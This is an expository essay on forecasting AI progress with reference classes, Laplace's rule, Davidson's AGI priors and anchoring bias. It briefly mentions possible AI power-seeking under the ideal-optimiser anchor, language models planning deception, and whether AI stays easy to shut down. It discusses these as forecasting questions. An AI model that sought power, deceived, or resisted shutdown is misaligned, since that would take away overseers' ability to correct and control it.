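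Project managers can argue for a smaller uplift only with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the past projects. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise requires any downward adjustment to pass a test of objectivity. This amounts to starting r at zero in Kahneman and Tversky's formula for any claim that a project will overrun less than usual, and raising it only if such claims have proved right before.

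Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, tested whether the method had worked. Across 39 British transport projects approved after 2003, the average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The Treasury review covered large public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which had smaller overruns to begin with. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which included many of the worst. And because the later budgets already contained the uplift, the smaller overrun shows only that budgets were more realistic, not that projects became cheaper to build.

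A better test is whether projects stayed within budget as often as planned. The British budgets were set to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 24 of the 39 projects (62%) stayed within them. Chance could explain the difference. Park also studied 68 projects in the United States, where planners didn't use reference classes and aimed for a 70% chance. Only 53% stayed within budget, too large a shortfall to be explained by chance. The costs of individual British projects were still very unpredictable, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

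The uplifts themselves changed as the classes grew. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the overruns for the Department for Transport:

| Project type | Projects in 2004 | Median | 80th percentile | Projects in 2020 | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
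| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

When a larger reference class replaced the original 46 rail projects, the budget with an even chance of being enough for a rail project estimated at £300 million fell from £420 million to £357 million. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful conclusions, but the median cost overrun in the original class was about twice that in the larger one. Both classes were overwhelmingly foreign, with 3 British projects in the first and 18 in the second.

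*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 articles on the method. In most of the direct comparisons it describes, the method did better than conventional forecasting. One exception came from Iceland, where the existing forecasts for transport projects were already fairly accurate. In a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, reference classes gave the best forecasts early on, but other statistical methods did better once the design was complete. This fits the formula, which gives details more weight as they become more predictive.

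Cantarelli and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about why projects overrun. Some blame optimism and deliberate underestimates by people seeking funding, and others blame complexity and honest error. An uplift works in either case if future projects overrun as much as past ones did. But planners who know that someone will add 40% to their estimate may submit a lower one, which would make an uplift based on past overruns too small.

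### When the event has never happened

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, but that doesn't make it impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way round this, known as the rule of succession. It treats each day or year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

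(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the ordinary success rate. A traveller whose first ten days in an unfamiliar country were all dry would put the chance of rain tomorrow at 1/12.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. To get the chance for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels:

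65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81.

The chance of success is therefore 1 − 65/81, or 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Using months as trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the research would be the same.

Davidson's solution is to keep the imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. A first-year chance of 1/300 corresponds to one success and 299 failures. After 64 real failures, the record has one success in 364 trials, so the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of 16 further failures is

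363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. The answer depends heavily on the first-year chance:

| First-year chance | Chance within the first 50 years | Chance from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

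The middle column helps judge whether a first-year chance is reasonable. Davidson chose 1/300 after looking at several reference classes, and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 plausible. He found ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build the most informative class. Eleven successful examples had taken a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance within 100 years, which gives a first-year chance of 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, but he thought they had little in common with AGI. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak, and people still disagree about which class AI belongs to.

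### Davidson's fuller estimate

A calendar year may be a poor definition of a trial, because far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined trials as percentage increases in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so there would be many more trials by 2036. With the central estimates of the first trial's chance of success, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar-year trials to 8% with trials based on researchers' work and 15% with trials based on computing power.

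The final estimate combines these three versions, each with an initial weight of 30%, and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson then adjusted each weight according to how well that version had predicted the failures so far. He also allowed some chance that the count should start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that Davidson found plausible, the 2036 figure ranged from 1% to 18%. He chose the initial weights by intuition, so the 8% still depends largely on judgment.

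One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability linked to all later trials. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that the inputs affect the results much more than this assumption does. As a check, Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance started much lower, but came within a factor of two of the simple model's within a few decades, because the models contained no information about how many steps remained.

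### Why visible progress doesn't count

Someone watching AI would want to know how many steps remain, but with calendar years as trials, the calculation only takes into account whether AGI has arrived. The best score on FrontierMath rose sharply during 2025, yet the model treats that year as one more failure, and the yearly chance falls from 1/368 to 1/369. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2025 gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 11/379, or 2.9%, down from 4.2%. Most of this drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, but nothing in the calculation can offset it.

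Counting researchers or computing power helps somewhat, because faster growth in either produces more trials per year. But both are inputs, so a breakthrough short of AGI doesn't change the forecast, and a decade of computing power counts the same whether it was productive or wasted.

Davidson left this evidence out on purpose. The model represents someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021, Davidson thought the omission made the model's near-term probability of AGI too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make that probability too low.

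The result is a prior, a probability to start from before considering other evidence. To update it, a forecaster can convert the 2.9% into odds of about 0.03 to 1, then multiply the odds by how much more likely the progress seen since 2020 would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it weren't. The forecaster has to judge this factor separately, because it can't be worked out by counting years of failure. A factor of 10 raises the odds to 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23%, and a factor of 30 gives a probability of 47%.

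## Choosing a reference class for AI

Davidson's forecasts of AGI varied with the reference class. A class of ambitious technologies gave a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, and a class of mathematical conjectures would give 6.4%. Other people have proposed classes that are much further apart, from failed prophecies to the Industrial Revolution and the origin of life.

### Why data alone can't settle the choice

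The philosopher John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that anything has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. An outcome can be common in one of these classes and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but two equally narrow classes can still give different frequencies.

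Many philosophers saw the reference class problem as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival theories have versions of the same problem. On his view, a probability always depends on some condition. The chance that someone dies this year, given that they are a 60-year-old smoker, may be definite, but that doesn't settle which condition to use for a particular person.

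Manheim (2020) considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live in *Multitudinous outside views*. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68, but Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Another possible class is dictators, or dictators of small countries. The closest match might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

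Statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does. But the effect of AI on the world is an individual case, and these tools can't solve the problem for individual cases, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025).

Choosing a reference class is easier with a good theory of what produces the outcome. When Manheim wrote, a Tesla share cost $1,800, but for 90% of the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000, so past prices were a poor guide. Manheim treats share prices as a random walk, in which the direction of the next move is unpredictable but its typical size is predictable. The relevant past cases are then price movements rather than prices, and option prices show how large a movement investors expect. In a forecasting tournament, Manheim used option prices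 and did far better on such questions than competitors who built their own models from historical data. He argues that the exact choice of class matters much less with a model this good, but forecasters have no comparable model of AI's effects.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

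They argue that a new AI method has to pass through several slow stages before it changes the economy. Developers turn the method into products, people learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little. Owners had to give each machine its own motor, and could then rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay contain early figures for AI that fit this pattern. About 40% of American adults may have been using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

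Some people find this history reassuring. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that two centuries of great technological advances haven't led to widespread job losses or social instability. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (Manheim, 2026) accepts the long-run benefits but argues that the largest transitions harmed most of the people who lived through them. Manheim estimates that farming worsened health for about 10,000 years and that industrialisation was harmful for about 100. If the harmful phase were a hundred times shorter for AI than for industrialisation, it would last one year, though that year could be terrible. Two cases are very little evidence for this pattern. One reader also objected that cities had been deadly and child labour normal long before factories, so industrialisation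 may not have caused all of the harm.

### AI as a new era of growth

The economist Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) compares the arrival of human-level machine intelligence to the farming and industrial revolutions. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 900 years. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another speed-up in that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The article gives a week to a month, which is shorter than its own figures imply.

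Even if AI belongs in this class, two cases give a very uncertain forecast. Suppose that n past cases and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. The next case is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all of them are ranked. It falls between the lowest and highest past values unless it takes first or last place, so the chance of this is

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

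With two cases, the chance that the next speed-up is between 60-fold and 250-fold is only one in three.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. In 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which suggested that the next transition was already overdue. But brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and a comparison with that era gives a date around 2075. Hanson considers it foolish either to expect every past pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns. Trends and reference classes can also give different answers about whether the economy really is speeding up.

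### AI as an overhyped technology

Comparing forecasts of transformative AI with past prophecies leads to the opposite conclusion. A LessWrong user called taw put these forecasts in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which has an alleged success rate of 0%.

Past forecasts about AI form a narrower reference class. CeSIA describes Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always seem to put AGI about 30 years away. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated in a detailed forecast that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2055, which was 35 years away. But in 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040, then 18 years away, which doesn't fit the law.

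Whether past forecasts were too bold also depends on whether they were about what AI could do or about demand for workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades, but adds that the growth doesn't seem to be due to any known ability in which radiologists outperform AI. Hinton was wrong about the demand for radiologists, but may have been much closer on what AI could do.

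The same split appears in a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about what the world would look like in 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls the essay's technical predictions eerily accurate but says its predictions about society mostly went in the wrong direction. Todd found that nearly everyone had recently underestimated AI progress, including on FrontierMath. Someone who collects forecasts about jobs may therefore conclude that people overestimate AI, while someone who collects forecasts of benchmark scores may conclude that people underestimate it.

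### AI as a more capable species

Some people think AI is more like the arrival of a new intelligent species than like electricity. Manheim raises this possibility in the 2026 essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a related class of fundamental changes in how complex things come to exist. Besides AI, the class includes the origin of life and the point when human design joined evolution as a source of complex things.

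This class suggests that forecasting continuity would be far too cautious, but we can't infer from two ancient events when change will come, how fast it will be, or whether the result will be good for people. Manheim notes that evolutionary transitions are an argument for a big change, but perhaps not for a bad outcome.

### The class depends on the question

Several of these arguments use the Industrial Revolution, but they look at different outcomes. Hanson measures growth, Manheim measures harm to the people alive at the time, and Narayanan uses the period to show how completely work can change. Some of the resulting forecasts are compatible, since AI could cause the temporary harm that Manheim expects whether it spreads slowly or quickly. But Hanson and Narayanan disagree about speed. Hanson estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy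 would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has affected the labour market as slowly as earlier technologies did, but thinks that its risks are abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), points out that they had made separate arguments about the labour market and about risk. A company has to reorganise its work to benefit from AI, but an attacker can cause harm without doing so. The history of factory motors is therefore useful for forecasting productivity but nearly useless for forecasting cyberattacks. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market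 in 2035, but argues that how far AI will change what it means to be human is a more important question.

### Should anyone use reference classes for unprecedented events?

Hanson warned in 2008 that people would find reasons to treat the next transition as an exception, as they had for the dotcom economy. Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that such warnings discourage people from considering further evidence. He called exchanging rival classes "reference class tennis".

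Yudkowsky begins with evidence that the outside view works. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. There are many such cases, and a new student differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many others. But Hanson's eras of growth are few and very unlike one another, so evidence that students should ignore the details of their plans doesn't show that forecasters should ignore the details of how AI works.

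Yudkowsky also argued that people could pick a fitting class after any outcome. If AI rapidly improves itself, they can compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy speeds up, to the start of farming; and if nothing happens, to a failed prophecy. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions. His essay *The Weak Inside View* uses this approach to predict that progress will speed up, without saying by how much. Such a prediction avoids false precision but is hard to score afterwards.

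Hanson replied in the comments that he had never relied on the growth figures alone and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought outside views, which rely on surface features that people already know to be useful, differ only in degree from inside views, which rely on hidden mechanisms and longer chains of inference. He said that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are simplifications too, and asked how well other people had predicted with them. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events behind each argument as plain facts, without labels such as "growth era", and asking how much we can learn about AI from them.

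Both demands are reasonable, but neither side's argument meets the other side's demand. Without their labels, two ancient changes in growth rates provide little evidence about AI, and the theory of self-improving AI had no record of successful predictions comparable to the evidence from students.

In a Center on Long-Term Risk post, Kokotajlo argues that reference classes work best when there is plenty of experience. He therefore thinks it is backwards to claim that forecasts of AGI takeoff must use the outside view because nobody has seen one. Following a comment from Yudkowsky, he distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. He thinks both are useful, and cites Davidson's classes as an example of reference classes backed by data. By his standard, most comparisons people make with AI are analogies.

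Kokotajlo's proposal to stop using the term "outside view" drew two main criticisms. One reviewer thought a permanent ban was too absolute, because remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions, and advised people instead to say more precisely what they mean. Another kept the term to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's advice very sensible but stood by the ban.

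Manheim (2020) advises consulting several classes, because each one depends on a model of the world and nobody knows which model is right. Combining them is difficult. Suppose three classes give an event chances of 5%, 20% and 60%, for an average of 28%. Adding a near-copy of the third class raises the average to 36% without adding any information. This can easily happen with AI, because the same few revolutions appear in many of the proposed classes. One commenter on the post recommended giving less weight to classes that overlap, and to fragile or implausible ones. Another pointed out that the possible classes are unlimited and that a forecaster's experience determines which ones come to mind, so the final range should be wider. Manheim agreed that weights are better than nothing, but thought that understanding the causes would help more.

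### Common errors in choosing a class

A forecaster who already has an answer can easily find a class to support it. Manheim admits that he had reached his conclusion about harmful transitions before he looked for more examples. He then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it listed farming, writing, metalworking, the fossil-fuel industrial revolution, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, the answer left out the harms, so he asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people affected in the near term. That wording makes agreement likely, and readers can allow for the bias only because Manheim published his questions. He also lists technologies that helped people almost at once, including vaccines, refrigeration and bicycles.

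Another mistake is to treat a class as neutral when it already assumes a theory. Two centuries of technology are reassuring about AI only if AI is like earlier technologies in the ways that matter, which people who worry about AI deny. ITIF recognises that dependence and argues that AI isn't unique. The class can't replace that argument. Putting AI with new species has the same weakness, because it assumes that AI systems will act independently. Narayanan and Kapoor are defending a causal account of how technology changes society, and they say in their guide that they aren't sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". Critics therefore have to challenge the causal claims and not just the comparison.

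A reference class can also go out of date when the process behind it changes. Narayanan uses self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example of a technology that has to learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life* compares the 20-year development of Waymo's cars, which had to be tested on the road at each stage, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at mathematics, because a computer can check many mathematical answers immediately. They are a better guide for work such as nursing, where mistakes can do serious harm and feedback is slow.

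### Testing a published example

CeSIA's estimate of how quickly AI might become dangerous draws on three cases: how long nuclear technology took to move from peaceful to military uses, how long language models took to go from basic text to planning deception, and how long the gene-editing method CRISPR took to go from discovery to widespread use requiring safety protocols. CeSIA suggests that dangerous capabilities often emerge within two to five years of a breakthrough.

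It doesn't give a separate figure for each case, and the figures depend heavily on which events mark the beginning and end:

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First bomb test, 1945 | 6.6 years |
| Nuclear technology | First reactor, 1942 | First bomb test, 1945 | 2.6 years |
| CRISPR | Demonstration as an editing tool, 2012 | Scientists' call to pause heritable human editing, 2015 | About 3 years |
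| CRISPR | Demonstration as an editing tool, 2012 | News of the first gene-edited babies, 2018 | About 6 years |

Only the shorter times fit the range of two to five years. Someone who chose the events after seeing the dates could support either answer. The nuclear case is also a poor example of a move from peaceful to military use, because the first reactor was part of the bomb project and nuclear power stations came after the bomb.

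All three cases became dangerous, or at least needed safety rules. Including only such cases rules out the answer "never" and probably makes the typical time look too short. Language models are also part of the AI progress that CeSIA wants to forecast, so they would be more useful as the start of a trend than as one of three cases.

The nuclear comparison also assumes that the two technologies face similar obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they don't, because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. In their view, rivals can match the best AI systems within months. If so, the time it took to build a bomb may be misleadingly long as a guide to AI.

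Steinhardt's rule of averaging three to five cases works for homework because the assignments resemble each other. But even with three perfectly chosen cases, the next case has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest, by the formula (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five cases the chance is 67%, and a 90% chance would require 19. CeSIA's range of two to five years is therefore best read as an illustration of the method, not an estimate of how long AI developers have to prepare.

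### Checks before using a class

A forecaster should write down the reference class before looking up any outcomes. The description should state which cases qualify, which events mark the start and end of the period being timed, and how to treat cases that never reach the end. For the spread of AI through the economy, the class could be every general-purpose technology listed in a textbook from before 2015, timed from its first commercial sale to its use by half of all firms. Nobody could have picked the cases on such an old list to support a view about ChatGPT. Technologies that haven't reached half of all firms would stay in the class, recorded as "not yet".

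The forecaster should then report the result from each plausible class as well as any average, especially when the classes rest on incompatible theories. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong about AI, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Averaging their forecast of several decades with a forecast of two years could give a date around 2040 that neither theory supports. Giving each theory a probability and keeping both dates is clearer.

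Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what evidence would show that AI doesn't belong in the class. For Narayanan and Kapoor, neither a disappointing new model nor a technical breakthrough is enough, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly. But they do make some predictions that could fail. For example, they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Similar tests are possible for the other classes:

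| Class | Evidence that AI doesn't belong |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Most large companies reorganise their work around AI within a few years |
| Farming and industrial revolutions | Machines do most mental work as well as people, but economic growth stays near its usual rate |
| Failed AI predictions | Bold forecasts with clear deadlines keep coming true |
| More capable species | AI systems remain as easy to direct and shut down as they become more capable |

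Each test needs a number and a date before anyone can apply it. "Within a few years" could become "more than half of companies with over 1,000 employees by the end of 2029", along with a rule for what counts as reorganising. Without such details, a forecaster can keep AI in a favoured class whatever happens.

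## Starting from an anchor and adjusting

A forecaster who can't find a good reference class often starts from a single value or comparison, called an anchor, and adjusts it. Leaving the anchor unadjusted gives a zeroth-order forecast, and adjusting it by the recent rate of change gives a first-order one.

The word "anchor" has several meanings. In psychology, anchoring is a bias in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. Steinhardt uses "anchor" for anything a forecaster deliberately compares future AI with, such as humans. In forecasts of when AI will match people, a "biological anchor" is a physical quantity, usually an amount of computation performed by brains. Forecasters who choose an anchor deliberately are still subject to the anchoring bias.

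### The anchoring bias

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

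An anchor can also come from someone's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Their underestimation resembles the exponential growth bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

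The probability of a single step can also be an anchor. A plan with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 48% chance of succeeding. Yet in an experiment with coloured marbles, most people chose to bet on a sequence like this rather than on a single event with a 50% chance.

Anchoring has replicated well when the anchor seems relevant to the question. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four questions from a 1995 experiment, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with 36 groups. The effect was statistically significant in every group on every question. The average difference between people given high and low anchors ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original. But *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on LessWrong, points out that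 in ordinary units, the differences were smaller than in the original. For Everest, the gap between typical answers fell from about 34,600 feet to 22,700.

Klein and colleagues used no wheel and truthfully told participants that the answer was above or below the anchor, so the anchor was a real clue. There is weaker evidence that openly random numbers affect estimates. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, but a smaller effect or none for random numbers. The LessWrong post describes a 2003 experiment in which the last two digits of students' social security numbers strongly influenced how much they would pay for products such as wine. Two later valuation experiments used dice rolled in front of participants and found no effect. *Anchoring in Economics*, an analysis of 53 studies of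 such valuations, found a moderate effect that was smaller than early studies had reported. The wheel experiment therefore illustrates anchoring but doesn't reliably measure how much a meaningless number affects estimates.

The post suggests that people may reasonably treat an anchor as a hint, since someone asking a question usually picks a number near the truth. This would explain why anchors influence people more when they know little about the quantity. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, also found smaller effects for less informative anchors and among people who felt they knew more. Today's AI systems are a very informative anchor for forecasting next year's systems, but much less so for forecasting those ten years away. A forecaster who gives them the same weight in both forecasts will adjust too little in the ten-year one.

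Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants in total. In one of them, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number half or twice the true length. The high anchors raised estimates by an average of 1,567 km, but a time limit made no significant difference. The test was imperfect because people with the time limit answered about twice as fast but didn't report feeling more hurried. The 1,968-person experiment fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation fairly well, so the cause is still uncertain.

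Knowing about anchoring bias may not help much. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, a replication of earlier experiments, found that warning people about the bias did not reduce it. A forecaster therefore needs a procedure that changes the starting point.

Intuitive ranges may be too narrow because people start from their best guess and move outwards too little. Asking the question differently can help. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values so extreme that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond them, but it did so 24% of the time. A second group saw these values and estimated the odds of the truth lying beyond them. Their median odds were 3 to 1 against, compared with the 9 to 1 the first group had intended. Events to which the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time, so their estimates were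 too high but closer to the truth than the first group's. Someone forecasting a benchmark score could therefore choose a range first, then separately estimate the chance that the score will exceed its upper end. If that chance is higher than they intended when choosing the range, the range is probably too narrow.

### Present AI, humans and ideal optimisers

Steinhardt's anchors are comparisons that can help a forecaster think of possibilities as well as estimate numbers. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) starts from the problem that AI systems often gain unplanned abilities as developers make them larger. Existing systems are a good first guide to future ones, but they can't reveal an ability that none of them has yet.

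Human abilities are a second anchor. A forecaster can list things that people do well and AI does badly, and expect sufficiently advanced AI to do them too. In 2022, Steinhardt's list included using tools such as search engines and software, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook, and pursuing a goal over months. AI agents now use software routinely, so the list was a useful supplement to forecasts based on what AI could do in 2022. But it gave no dates, and comparing AI with people encourages forecasters to assume that AI has human motives or weaknesses.

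Steinhardt's third anchor is an ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that pursues its objective perfectly. Thinking about this system led people to expect that a model trained to produce likely text would repeat common falsehoods, because nothing in its objective rewards truth. The anchor also suggests that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, since power helps with most of them. But it ignores nearly everything known about real neural networks, such as their tendency to apply what they have learned to new cases in natural ways. It therefore allows too many predictions, some of which are probably too pessimistic.

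In a follow-up post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave present AI a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments, including the ideal optimiser, 2. Humans got only 0.3, partly because they are a single example. Steinhardt thought it was also defensible to weight thought experiments twice as heavily as present AI, but not to weight either one five times as heavily as the other.

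Suppose the chance that some new behaviour will appear is 5% judging by present AI, 30% judging by complex systems, and 60% judging by thought experiments. The 4:3:2 weights give an average of 26%. Someone who used only present AI and thought experiments would get 14% if they weighted them 5:1 and 51% if they weighted them 1:5.

A commenter on the post doubted that general weights make sense, because future AI will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought the weights revealed hidden disagreements. The weights are more useful for that than for calculating a probability, because the hard part is deciding what each anchor implies about the question.

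### The case against anchoring on present abilities

Even a weight of 4 for present AI may be too high for a forecast ten years ahead. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that forecasters who start from current systems keep underestimating the range of tasks AI will learn to do.

Erdil's first example is an influential 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed a programmer would have to write rules for every situation, so computers would do best on problems people could specify precisely. Within a decade, neural networks were doing many tasks by learning from examples, although nobody had written the rules or understood the models' internal calculations.

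The most successful AI systems between 2012 and 2019 learned to predict labels or outcomes from examples, so economists began to describe AI as "prediction machines" and expected it to make prediction cheap. They didn't foresee systems that write and draw. Language models do work by predicting the next piece of a text, so the description was right about the mechanism, but it was a poor guide to the tasks AI would perform. Erdil thinks that people who now picture future AI as cheaper and better chatbots are repeating the mistake. He also cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. It didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

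These examples show that the mistake is common. But Erdil chose them because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often forecasts based on present abilities turn out right, especially over a year or two.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Erdil's most detailed target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation uses four inputs:

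- Large language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI would save about 30% of the labour cost of each automated task.
- Labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15%.

The share of tasks that AI makes cheaper is 0.2 × 0.23 = 4.6%. A task that costs 15% less gives 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much output for the same money, a gain of 17.6%. Erdil therefore gets

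0.2 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%.

Multiplying by the 15% saving instead gives 0.69%, which matches Acemoglu's 0.7%. Either way, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a technology that is just a better version of current language models, but objects that the calculation leaves out the many tasks that AI couldn't do at all in 2024 and will probably learn during the decade. Erdil expects these tasks to produce most of the economic gains.

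Several points favour Acemoglu's side. If companies reorganise as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, new abilities may have little effect on output by 2034. Acemoglu thought even 0.7% might be too high, because the measured savings came from tasks that AI can learn easily. Allowing for harder tasks reduced the gain to about 0.5%. The calculation also uses observed quantities, so critics can say which one they reject. Erdil gives strong reasons to expect a larger effect, but the essay doesn't estimate how many new tasks AI will learn or how fast companies will use it for them.

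### Present rates of change can mislead too

Erdil also warns against anchoring on the present rate of change. In 2012, Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level AI the field had covered in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or longer. An answer of 10%, for example, would imply another 180 years.

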